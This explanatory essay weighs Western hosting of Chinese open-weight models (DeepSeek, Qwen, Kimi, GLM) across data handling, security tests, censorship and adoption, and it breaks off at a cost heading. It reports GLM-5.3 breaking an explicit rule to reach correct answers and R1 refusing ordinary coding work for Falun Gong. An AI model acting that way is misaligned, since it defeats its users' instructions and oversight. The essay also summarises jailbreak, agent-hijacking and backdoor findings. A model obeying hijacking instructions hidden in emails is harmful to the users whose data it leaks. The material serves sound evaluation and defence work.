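# Should Western companies and clouds host and build on Chinese open-weight AI models?

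## Where the model runs, and who then holds the data

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone may download the weights and run the model, though the developer usually keeps the training data private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers. Since then the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) have supplied many of the most capable open-weight models. American cloud companies rent these models out from their own data centres, and Western firms build them into products. Supporters cite low cost, a wider choice of models and control over data. Critics cite weak safeguards, political censorship, possible hidden behaviour and reliance on firms that answer to Chinese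 law.

Some of these worries concern the model and others concern the company that operates it, but people who talk about "using DeepSeek" often don't distinguish the two. The same weights can run on a server in China, on an Amazon machine in Virginia or on a laptop with no internet connection. So a company needs to decide where to run the model before it can say much about the risk to its data.

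### What happens when a model answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software turns each token in the text so far into a list of numbers, then multiplies those lists by the model's weights through many layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

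R1 has 671 billion weights. They sit in files, and answering a question does not alter them. A customer's name in a prompt therefore does not pass into the weights; it could get there only if someone later trained the model on the conversation. Nor can a file of numbers open a connection to the company that made it. Data leaves through the software around the model: the app, the server that receives the request, the logs, or any tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, that the operator connects to it. (Some downloads bundle program code with the weights, and code can open connections. A careful operator loads only the numbers, or reads the code first.)

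The machine running the model usually has to hold the prompt in readable form while it computes an answer. Encrypting the prompt in transit protects it from eavesdroppers, but not from whoever operates the machine.

### One customer record in three places

Suppose an employee of a European insurer pastes a customer's complaint into a model and asks for a summary. The complaint contains a name, an address, a policy number and a remark about an illness.

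If the employee uses DeepSeek's own app or website, the complaint goes to DeepSeek, which has acknowledged storing data on servers in China, according to Fortune's *U.S. legislators move to ban DeepSeek from government devices* (2025). DeepSeek's staff can read it there, and so can anyone who breaks into the servers. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services, as Bereziuk notes in *Microsoft employees banned from using Chinese chatbot DeepSeek*. This legal power is not evidence that officials have read any particular firm's prompts, but the insurer would have no way of finding out if they had.

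With cloud hosting, a Western cloud company runs its own copy of the weights and sells access to the model. The complaint now goes to a data centre belonging to, say, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which rents out models through a service called Bedrock. In *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS promised that it does not share prompts or answers with any model's developer, and that it encrypts data in storage and in transit. The insurer cannot inspect Amazon's machines to check the promise. But if it already keeps its policy files on AWS, it trusts AWS with much the same information, and sending the complaint to a Chinese model there gives no other company access to it.

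American law does apply to the record in this arrangement, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities compel an American provider to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. Location also matters. When AWS began offering R1 as a managed service in March 2025, it ran the model only in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, so a European insurer's complaint would have been sent to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1, which AWS added that September, was also available from London and Stockholm.

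If the insurer self-hosts, it runs the downloaded weights on machines it owns or rents. On its own machines, the complaint never leaves the company, and only its administrators, or someone who gets past them, could read it. On rented machines, the cloud provider still has physical control, and the law of the provider's country applies again. The full R1 is hard to self-host because, at one byte per weight, it needs about 671 gigabytes of memory just to load, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips has. DeepSeek also made much smaller versions by distillation, which means training other models on R1's outputs. Microsoft prepared some of these to run on its Copilot+ laptops. They keep the complaint on the employee's laptop, but they are considerably less capable than the full R1.

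The insurer also has to handle security itself, and it may or may not be better at this than a cloud company. An unsecured log database is just as exposed in Lyon as in Hangzhou.

### DeepSeek's servers and app in early 2025

The comparison is apt because DeepSeek had left such a database open. In late January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined what DeepSeek exposed to the public internet and found two unusual open ports leading to a database that required no password. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems in plain text. An outsider could have run any query on the database and, depending on its settings, perhaps copied files from the server.

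Wiz's search took "minutes", Fortune (2025) reported from the company's account. Wiz only listed what was in the database and alerted DeepSeek, which promptly secured it. Wiz showed that the database was exposed but did not report that anyone else had found it. The exposure would still be serious for the insurer, because a complaint pasted into the chatbot that month might have been in those logs.

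About a week later NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, published an examination of DeepSeek's iPhone app. Its testers ran the app on real devices and watched what it stored and sent. They reported several flaws:

- The app's developers had switched off, for the whole app, the iOS protection that blocks unencrypted connections, and the app sent some registration and device data in the clear.
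- For some of its encryption the app used Triple DES, an obsolete algorithm, with a key written into the app itself. Anyone who takes the app apart can recover such a key.
- A cache on the phone held a username, a password and encryption keys, which an attacker could recover in certain conditions, notably with physical access to an unlocked device.
- The app sent tracking data to Volcengine, a cloud platform belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. One Volcengine address resolved to a machine in the United States on an American telecom company's network, so a server's location did not show who received the data.

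NowSecure warns that DeepSeek's app transmits "sensitive data" without encryption, which is somewhat broader than its published examples support. The unencrypted requests in those examples carried language settings, device descriptions and identifiers, while the addresses listed for the chat itself use encrypted connections. On this evidence, an eavesdropper on a café network could have profiled the phone and tampered with some of its requests, but could not simply have read the chats. DeepSeek could still read them when they reached its servers.

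Both investigations concern DeepSeek's own service, and neither team examined the model's weights. An open database in DeepSeek's network does not affect a copy of R1 in Amazon's network. NowSecure made the same distinction when it urged companies to remove the app but suggested that those who wanted the model host it themselves or use a version hosted by a company like Microsoft.

It warned, though, that censorship built into the model remains wherever the model runs, unless someone customises it. The same is true of everything else that training put into the weights. Moving the model ends data storage in China, the app's tracking and the developer's view of the prompts. It also ends the developer's ability to change the model without notice, because a downloaded copy stays the same until its operator replaces it. It does not fix slanted answers, weak resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written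 to make a model answer requests it is trained to refuse) or a backdoor, if there is one. An agent that can read and send the insurer's email may still leak the complaint if an instruction hidden in a message hijacks the agent, whoever owns the server.

### What the clouds did, and why

The large American clouds began hosting R1 within days of its release. Microsoft added it to Azure AI Foundry, its catalogue of models for business customers, on 29 January 2025. In *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft presented it as one more entry among over 1,800 models, and gave cost and the speed at which developers could experiment as its reasons. It wrote that R1 had gone through "rigorous red teaming", meaning deliberate attacks by testers, as well as automated safety evaluations and security reviews, but the announcement included no test results. A content filter was on by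 default, and customers could turn it off.

AWS followed a day later. At first its customers could deploy R1 through a marketplace or import the weights themselves. From 10 March, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), they could call it like any other Bedrock model while Amazon ran the servers. AWS said thousands of customers had deployed R1 models by then, but it did not separate trials from finished products. It too stressed cost and convenience. It also advised customers to check the output for bias and monitor the results, and "strongly" recommended adding Bedrock Guardrails, its own filtering product, which customers had to set up themselves. AWS repeated the cautions about privacy and bias in *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock*.

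By 2026 Amazon regularly offered Chinese models. In February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 Coder Next, two versions of GLM 4.7, and M2.1 from the Shanghai company MiniMax. All six came from Chinese developers, and AWS described them as the most capable open-weight models available. AWS added GLM 5 and MiniMax M2.5 to Bedrock in March (*Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). In May it added GLM-5.1 to SageMaker JumpStart, which sets up a model on machines the customer rents (*Two new models for agentic coding and efficient AI are now available*, 2026). AWS added Kimi K3 to Bedrock in September.

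Clouds charge for the computing a model uses, whoever trained it, so they earn money from hosting Chinese models too. One Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *AWS在中国押注Agentic AI拐点* (2026), puts this commercial motive first. According to Huxiu, Amazon's capital spending had climbed to $200 billion for 2026, and it needed customers who would fill the new data centres quickly. AWS also wanted a well-known name like Moonshot to show to other Chinese firms going abroad, as Microsoft had OpenAI to show to business customers. This is an outsider's reading of Amazon's strategy, but it fits how the relationship developed. By July, *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), from the Chinese trade site IT168, described Moonshot selling Kimi through Amazon's marketplace and planning joint products with AWS for finance, health care and manufacturing. It also reported that Bedrock's Guardrails would apply to Kimi automatically,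 which would be firmer than the optional filters of 2025.

R1's MIT licence lets a cloud host the model without paying its developer. For the later Kimi K3, AWS shares revenue with Moonshot based on customer usage, 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a news item from the business outlet Yicai. Moonshot was pursuing similar terms with several other foreign clouds. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* called it the first time a Chinese developer had supplied the world's three biggest clouds on a revenue share, but both reports name only AWS among those three.

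Calculating a share based on usage requires a count of calls but no copy of the prompts, so the deal need not change who reads the insurer's complaint, though part of the insurer's bill does go to Beijing. Kimi K3 also runs under a similar agreement on Alibaba Cloud's Bailian platform, which a Chinese company operates. If an insurer approves "Kimi K3 in the cloud" without naming the cloud, it hasn't settled the most important question about its data, which is who will hold it.

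### Blocking the app while hosting the model

None of these arrangements helps if employees install the app on their own phones. On 13 February 2025, Microsoft (2025) distinguished the R1 model from DeepSeek's consumer app, warned its security customers that staff who adopt such apps without approval can leak data, and offered tools for discovering which AI apps people in an organisation use. NowSecure told companies to remove DeepSeek's app from both managed devices and employees' own devices used for work. In *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025), the IT department at Canada's University of Waterloo "strongly" recommended that everyone at the university delete the app from their mobile devices. The responses ranged from a recommendation to outright removal, but a vendor's advice and one university's notice do not measure how common blocking became.

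If a company only bans a model, an employee who needs to summarise a complaint can still use it on a personal phone. This is a practical reason to offer an approved version of the model at the same time, and Microsoft is the clearest example of a company doing both.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the company's policy to a Senate committee on 8 May 2025. Senator Jacky Rosen, who had introduced a bill against DeepSeek on government devices, asked how to approach models from adversarial countries. Smith answered that DeepSeek had produced an app and an open model (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). He said Microsoft did not let its employees use the app and had kept it out of its app store, citing data going back to China and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. Microsoft treated the model differently, he said, because it had been able to "go in it,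 analyze it, and change the code in the model" to remove what he called harmful side effects. Four weeks later Microsoft added an updated R1 to Azure, and Moneypenny (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, reported four times as many deployments in under 36 hours as for the original.

Barring the app while selling the model is consistent, at least as far as Smith's first reason goes, because who receives the data depends on where the model runs. If a Microsoft employee pastes a customer's complaint into the app, it goes to DeepSeek, but it stays with Microsoft if the employee sends it to R1 on Azure instead.

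The second reason is harder to dismiss, because a slant in the answers comes from the weights, and Azure runs those too. On this point, the policy depends on the changes Smith described, but few details of them are public. "Code" is an imprecise word for what would need changing, because a model's answers depend mostly on its weights, which can be changed only by further training. Microsoft's January announcement had mentioned testing and a content filter, but not retraining. A filter that screens for violence or abuse may not catch a one-sided paragraph about Taiwan.

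Microsoft was more specific a year later, when it considered putting a Chinese model into its own product. It told Axios that it was exploring DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper option in Copilot Cowork, its AI agent for office work (*Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork*, 2026). Customers would choose whether to use the model, and Microsoft would host it entirely on Azure. This time Microsoft said that it had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) and added safeguards, some of them to reduce bias. An insurer that buys a modified model like this can check its contract to see where the complaint will go, but it can only find out whether the extra training worked by testing the model.

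## Testing the weights for security flaws, hidden triggers and censorship

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Security companies, government institutes and rival developers have done so since January 2025, and their results on jailbreaks and agent hijacking are good enough to guide a purchase. Tests are much weaker for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours deliberately put into a model that appear only when a particular trigger occurs.

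### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

In late January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested an automated jailbreak on R1 using 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. The jailbreak worked on all 50. It worked 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview, but 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model that Western clouds already hosted.

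CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, made a broader comparison that September. It tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

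In a jailbreak, the user seeks the harmful answer, whereas in agent hijacking an outsider harms the user by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on frontier US models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials. Hijacking is the more serious weakness for an insurer whose agent reads customers' complaints, because anyone can send a complaint.

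CAISI is part of the US government, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited its results in calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Cisco's earlier result on jailbreaks supports CAISI's, and CAISI has since published findings that favour a Chinese model.

Those findings come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. CAISI gave each model the tools of an office assistant in a simulated workspace and hid attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents the model would read. For each model, it used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best in separate practice scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

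CAISI then ran an automated system that keeps inventing attacks tailored to one model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The ranking is tentative because CAISI ran the test five times, with one malicious task delivered by one route. This test still probably matters more than the clean score on public attacks, because a determined attacker will write new ones. An attacker who knows that the insurer uses GLM-5.2 can download the same weights and test attacks in private for as long as he likes. With a closed model, he has to test them on the developer's servers, where the developer may notice.

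### Bare weights against finished products

CAISI explains in the appendix to its 2026 comparison that the American models had an extra layer of protection in the security and safeguard tests. A commercial AI service has two layers. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and separate software screens its inputs and outputs. CAISI tested the American models with both layers on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights on its own servers and added no screening.

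This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between a subscription to Opus 4.8 and a bare copy of GLM-5.2. It doesn't show whose weights are better trained, because some of the American advantage may come from the software rather than the weights. A similar caution applies to the 2025 results, because CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models from local weights then, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, while the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public. The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to dismiss for this reason, but these figures don't show how much of it a good filter would close.

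A host can add the missing protection. One filter checks each prompt and blocks those that look like a jailbreak or a dangerous request, and another checks each answer before the user sees it. For an agent, the host can also check incoming documents for hidden instructions, limit which tools the agent may use, and require a person's approval before it sends an email or runs a program. Amazon's Guardrails and Azure's content filter are products of this kind. CAISI did not test any Chinese model behind a cloud's filters, and it warned that results for hosted versions may differ from its own.

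Filters protect a company that wants them, but they do little against anyone who wants to avoid them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can run the model without filters, and that further training can also undo its refusals. CAISI likewise cautions that its results for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse the model, because they cover only misuse through prompts.

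Even through prompts alone, the results were mixed. CAISI put 30 openly malicious requests about hacking to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI set it to work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, without any malicious framing, it never refused. It also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the same willingness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

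Z.ai said it had done more for its next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that the company described systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on.

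A separate test by the security company Irregular makes this result easier to believe. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular ran the released weights through 13 simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three.

Most of this hardly affects whether an insurer should use GLM-5.3 to summarise complaints. A criminal who wants help with an attack can download the weights whatever the insurer decides. The model's refusals matter to the insurer mainly if it opens a chatbot to the public, because a stranger might then get the chatbot to produce something harmful under the insurer's name.

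Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws in open-source code and explicitly forbade it to write out code it remembered from training. The model repeatedly did so anyway, and used the remembered code to reach the right answer. A customer who checked only the answers would not have noticed the broken rule. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a coding exercise might also break a rule about which customer files it may open, so Irregular advises companies to test how well a model follows restrictions before they give it more access.

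### Flawed code for Tibetan clients

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether politically sensitive words in a prompt affect the quality of unrelated work. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The researchers combined each task with 121 variants of a background instruction, none of which had any bearing on the code required. The variants told the model whom it was working for, such as a bank, a cybersecurity company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The researchers sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

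R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the instruction said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, and 19% of the time when the instruction included no such detail. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike rounds this up to "almost 50%", which readers could mistake for the share of code that was flawed.

That comparison rests on far fewer than 30,250 answers. Fifty tasks sent five times give 250 answers for each variant, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers. If the 19% also rests on 250 answers, the difference is about 20 answers. If the answers are independent, the true increase could be roughly 1 to 16 points. And with 121 variants, about six would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone. CrowdStrike says that several variants had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and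 Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) made the code significantly less secure. Effects on just these subjects are unlikely to be due to chance, so this pattern is better evidence than the size of any single increase.

CrowdStrike had another AI model grade the code. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader was 91% accurate at recognising vulnerable code. If the grader erred equally often with and without the sensitive words, errors at that rate would obscure a real difference more than they would create a false one.

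R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always wrote it, a difference that is hard to attribute to noise. In some of these cases, R1's visible reasoning contained a complete plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike's researchers don't think DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. That training could have led R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave worse in areas the training didn't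 cover. CrowdStrike offers this as a possible explanation and says it lacks the information to tell whether it is correct.

The pattern also makes a poor backdoor. A backdoor is meant to work when its trigger appears, but almost three quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system had no such flaw, while about a fifth of the ordinary answers did. The triggers are well-known political subjects that any critic of China would test early. A careful saboteur might still want a small, deniable rise in errors, and the figures can't exclude that. Showing intent would require evidence about the training, such as the data DeepSeek used or a twin model trained without the political material. Whether or not the flaws are deliberate, a company writing software for a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation has good reason to avoid R1.

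### Why clean results cannot rule out a backdoor

Suppose the insurer sends a model 30,000 typical complaints and finds nothing wrong with any of the summaries. If the model failed on a fraction *p* of such complaints, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tries would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. With *n* = 30,000, the insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 10,000 complaints of this kind.

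The bound holds only for complaints like those in the sample. An attacker would choose a trigger that ordinary customers never write, so the model could pass all 30,000 tests and still misbehave every time the attacker sends the right phrase. Testers have almost no chance of guessing that phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences. Earlier work by Anthropic also showed that harmful behaviour planted in a model can survive later safety training, so a host can't rely on extra fine-tuning to remove it.

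Microsoft researchers tried a different approach in February 2026. They identified three signs that a backdoor leaves inside a model, and built a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the behavior it sets off.

The first involves attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text influences the next token. In a model with a backdoor, the trigger's tokens attract attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes far more predictable. A request for a poem normally has many possible continuations, but the trigger may leave only one.

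Another clue is that models memorise fragments of their training text, and models with a backdoor memorised the examples that created it especially well. With suitable prompting, the researchers could get a model to repeat some of those examples, sometimes including the trigger itself. The last sign is that part of the trigger phrase, in some models a single token, is often enough to set off the behaviour, so a searcher doesn't need to find the exact wording.

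The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and scores each one against the three signs. It then returns a ranked list of likely triggers. Microsoft tested it on open-weight models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (weights), some clean and some with backdoors that its researchers had added. Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms.

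The leading Chinese models are far larger than those Microsoft tested. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the base model of GLM-5.3 at 700 billion parameters, slightly more than R1 and fifty times the largest model Microsoft tested. The method runs a model without training it, so it might well work at that size, but Microsoft's published tests stop at 14 billion parameters.

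The scanner's other limits may matter more. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and has more difficulty when the response varies, as it would if a programming assistant were made to write insecure code, which is most plausibly what a backdoor in one would do. The researchers also tested the scanner on backdoors they had made themselves, and a capable opponent who has read their work could try to avoid the signs they describe. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. That seems right, because a clean scan is only mildly reassuring, though a hit would be a strong reason to reject a model.

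An employee or intruder at an American developer could also plant a backdoor. Customers of a closed model would have more trouble finding it, because Microsoft's scanner needs the weights and those customers can only reach the model through a server. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so any laboratory can examine the same file, and the developer can't quietly withdraw it if someone finds a backdoor.

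One reason to worry more about Chinese models than American ones is that the Chinese state has an interest in access to Western companies and legal power over the developers. The other is that a Western customer who discovered sabotage could sue an American supplier much more easily. Both make caution reasonable for software that controls a power station. But neither is evidence that a backdoor exists, and none of the tests described here found a deliberate one in a Chinese developer's released weights.

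Where a company gets its copy also matters. Open-weight models often pass through several rounds of alteration by different people in different countries, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could introduce a backdoor. A derivative from an anonymous uploader may well be riskier than the original from Z.ai, and derivatives of American models carry the same risk. An insurer can easily avoid this risk by downloading from the developer's official page and checking that the files match the published originals.

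### Censorship, and an attempt to train it out

Political slant is easier to test for than a backdoor because the sensitive subjects are known. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The language of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the average share of the party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, close to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but only 7% in English. The model was also relatively uncensored in Spanish and Arabic. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier results because CAISI had since enlarged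 its set of questions. An insurer that tested Kimi only in English would miss most of the censorship its Chinese-speaking customers might see.

Taiwan will seldom come up in a summary of a burst pipe, but it might in a travel insurer's notes on political risk, a news digest or a school's study aid. Companies that use a model for such work can try to retrain it, as Perplexity, an American AI search company, did with R1 in February 2025. It called the result R1-1776, after the year of American independence.

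Perplexity had experts list about 300 subjects that the Chinese authorities censor, then used the list to build a classifier that recognises questions on these subjects in several languages. It used the classifier to gather 40,000 user prompts and trained R1 on them, together with factual answers and the reasoning that led to them. It then put more than 1,000 sensitive questions to the new model and used human annotators and AI judges to check whether each answer was evasive or sanitised. It also tested the model on mathematics and reasoning to check that the retraining had not damaged its other abilities. Perplexity reported that the censorship was almost gone and the other abilities were intact, but it had chosen the subjects, done the training and designed the test itself.

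Outside researchers later tested the 70-billion-weight version of R1-1776 for subjects it avoided. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues wrote the opening words of the model's replies and let it continue. The model showed little censorship at full precision, but refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions returned in a quantised copy, in which each weight is rounded to take up less memory.

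Hosts routinely quantise models to save money, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a reduced-precision version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. So a vendor's report on the full-precision model may not describe the copy a customer rents. Customers have to test the copy they rent with their own sensitive questions, in every language their users write in.

If CrowdStrike is right about the cause of the flawed code, retraining like Perplexity's should reduce those flaws too. CrowdStrike published no result for R1-1776, so a software company with Uyghur or Tibetan clients would need to compare the model's code with the original R1's before relying on it.

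## Weighing cost and quality against dependence on Chinese developers

Many Western companies already use Chinese open-weight models, but nobody can count these companies directly because a company can download the weights without paying the developer or telling anyone. Researchers have to estimate use from evidence such as download counts, and every estimate is incomplete.

### How widely companies use the models

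*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

Each request for a model's files counts as a download. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a cloud that fetches DeepSeek once and rents it to thousands of customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of all downloads, so the figures mostly reflect small Qwen models. DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, whose best-known models are far larger, have many fewer downloads.

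Derivatives are better evidence of use, because someone has made the effort to modify the model. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models. But that figure includes only published derivatives, and a company that trains a model on its customers' complaints will normally keep the result private.

Lambert and Brand also used traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Among the ten most-used open-weight models each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These figures leave out closed models such as GPT and Claude. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts the Chinese share of "global AI workloads" at 30% by the end of 2025, but this can only be a rough guess because nobody can see the traffic on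 companies' private servers.

None of these counts separates Western users from Chinese ones, but a study of scientific papers does. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used in their work. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 22% used Qwen. After adjustment for differences between the papers, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of papers with an author at a Chinese institution, but in only 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Other open-weight models appeared in 18.5% of the second group, twice as often as Chinese ones. The study covers scientists rather than companies, but it suggests that worldwide totals exaggerate how much the West relies on Chinese models.

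The most detailed evidence about companies comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The committees obtained documents and briefings from three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, a task much like the insurer's work on complaints. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, so DoorDash may have spent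 as little as $125,000 running all 25.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so neither would have appeared in sales figures. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the House committees chose companies that already used Chinese models, and call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". Three companies chosen this way can't show how common it is to use Chinese models.

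Executives at two of the companies, Airbnb and DoorDash, had spoken openly about using Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) identifies this remark as the committees' main reason for concern. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang wrote in July 2026 that the company's code reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that DoorDash's researchers said the pair cost less and did better on the company's own test than the Anthropic models it had been using. After the committees wrote to DoorDash, a spokesperson told reporters that the company looked forward to discussing how it "safely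 and responsibly" uses AI, including open-weight models (Quartz, 2026).

### How far the models lag

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models. To compare models, CAISI estimates an ability θᵢ for each model *i* and a difficulty δⱼ for each benchmark task *j*, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. It then compares the abilities of Chinese and American models by release date.

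On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models only about two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and some are not public. V4 Pro scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can prepare a model for a public test, even unintentionally, so the private result is probably a better guide to work the model hasn't seen before.

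Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

The newest figure, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is shorter. Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then counted the days from that date to the open-weight model's release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for R1 at their releases. Raschka and CAISI used different tests, so the drop from eight months to two doesn't measure how much the gap has narrowed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so the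 gap has been about this short before and later widened.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the job. A model at the level of GPT-5.2 is good enough to summarise complaints. An agent that settles claims over dozens of steps has more chances to go wrong, so a better model may pay for itself. Even for programming, one of the harder jobs, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the work for which companies pay Anthropic. By contrast, it says nobody used R1 for anything of economic value.

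### What the work costs

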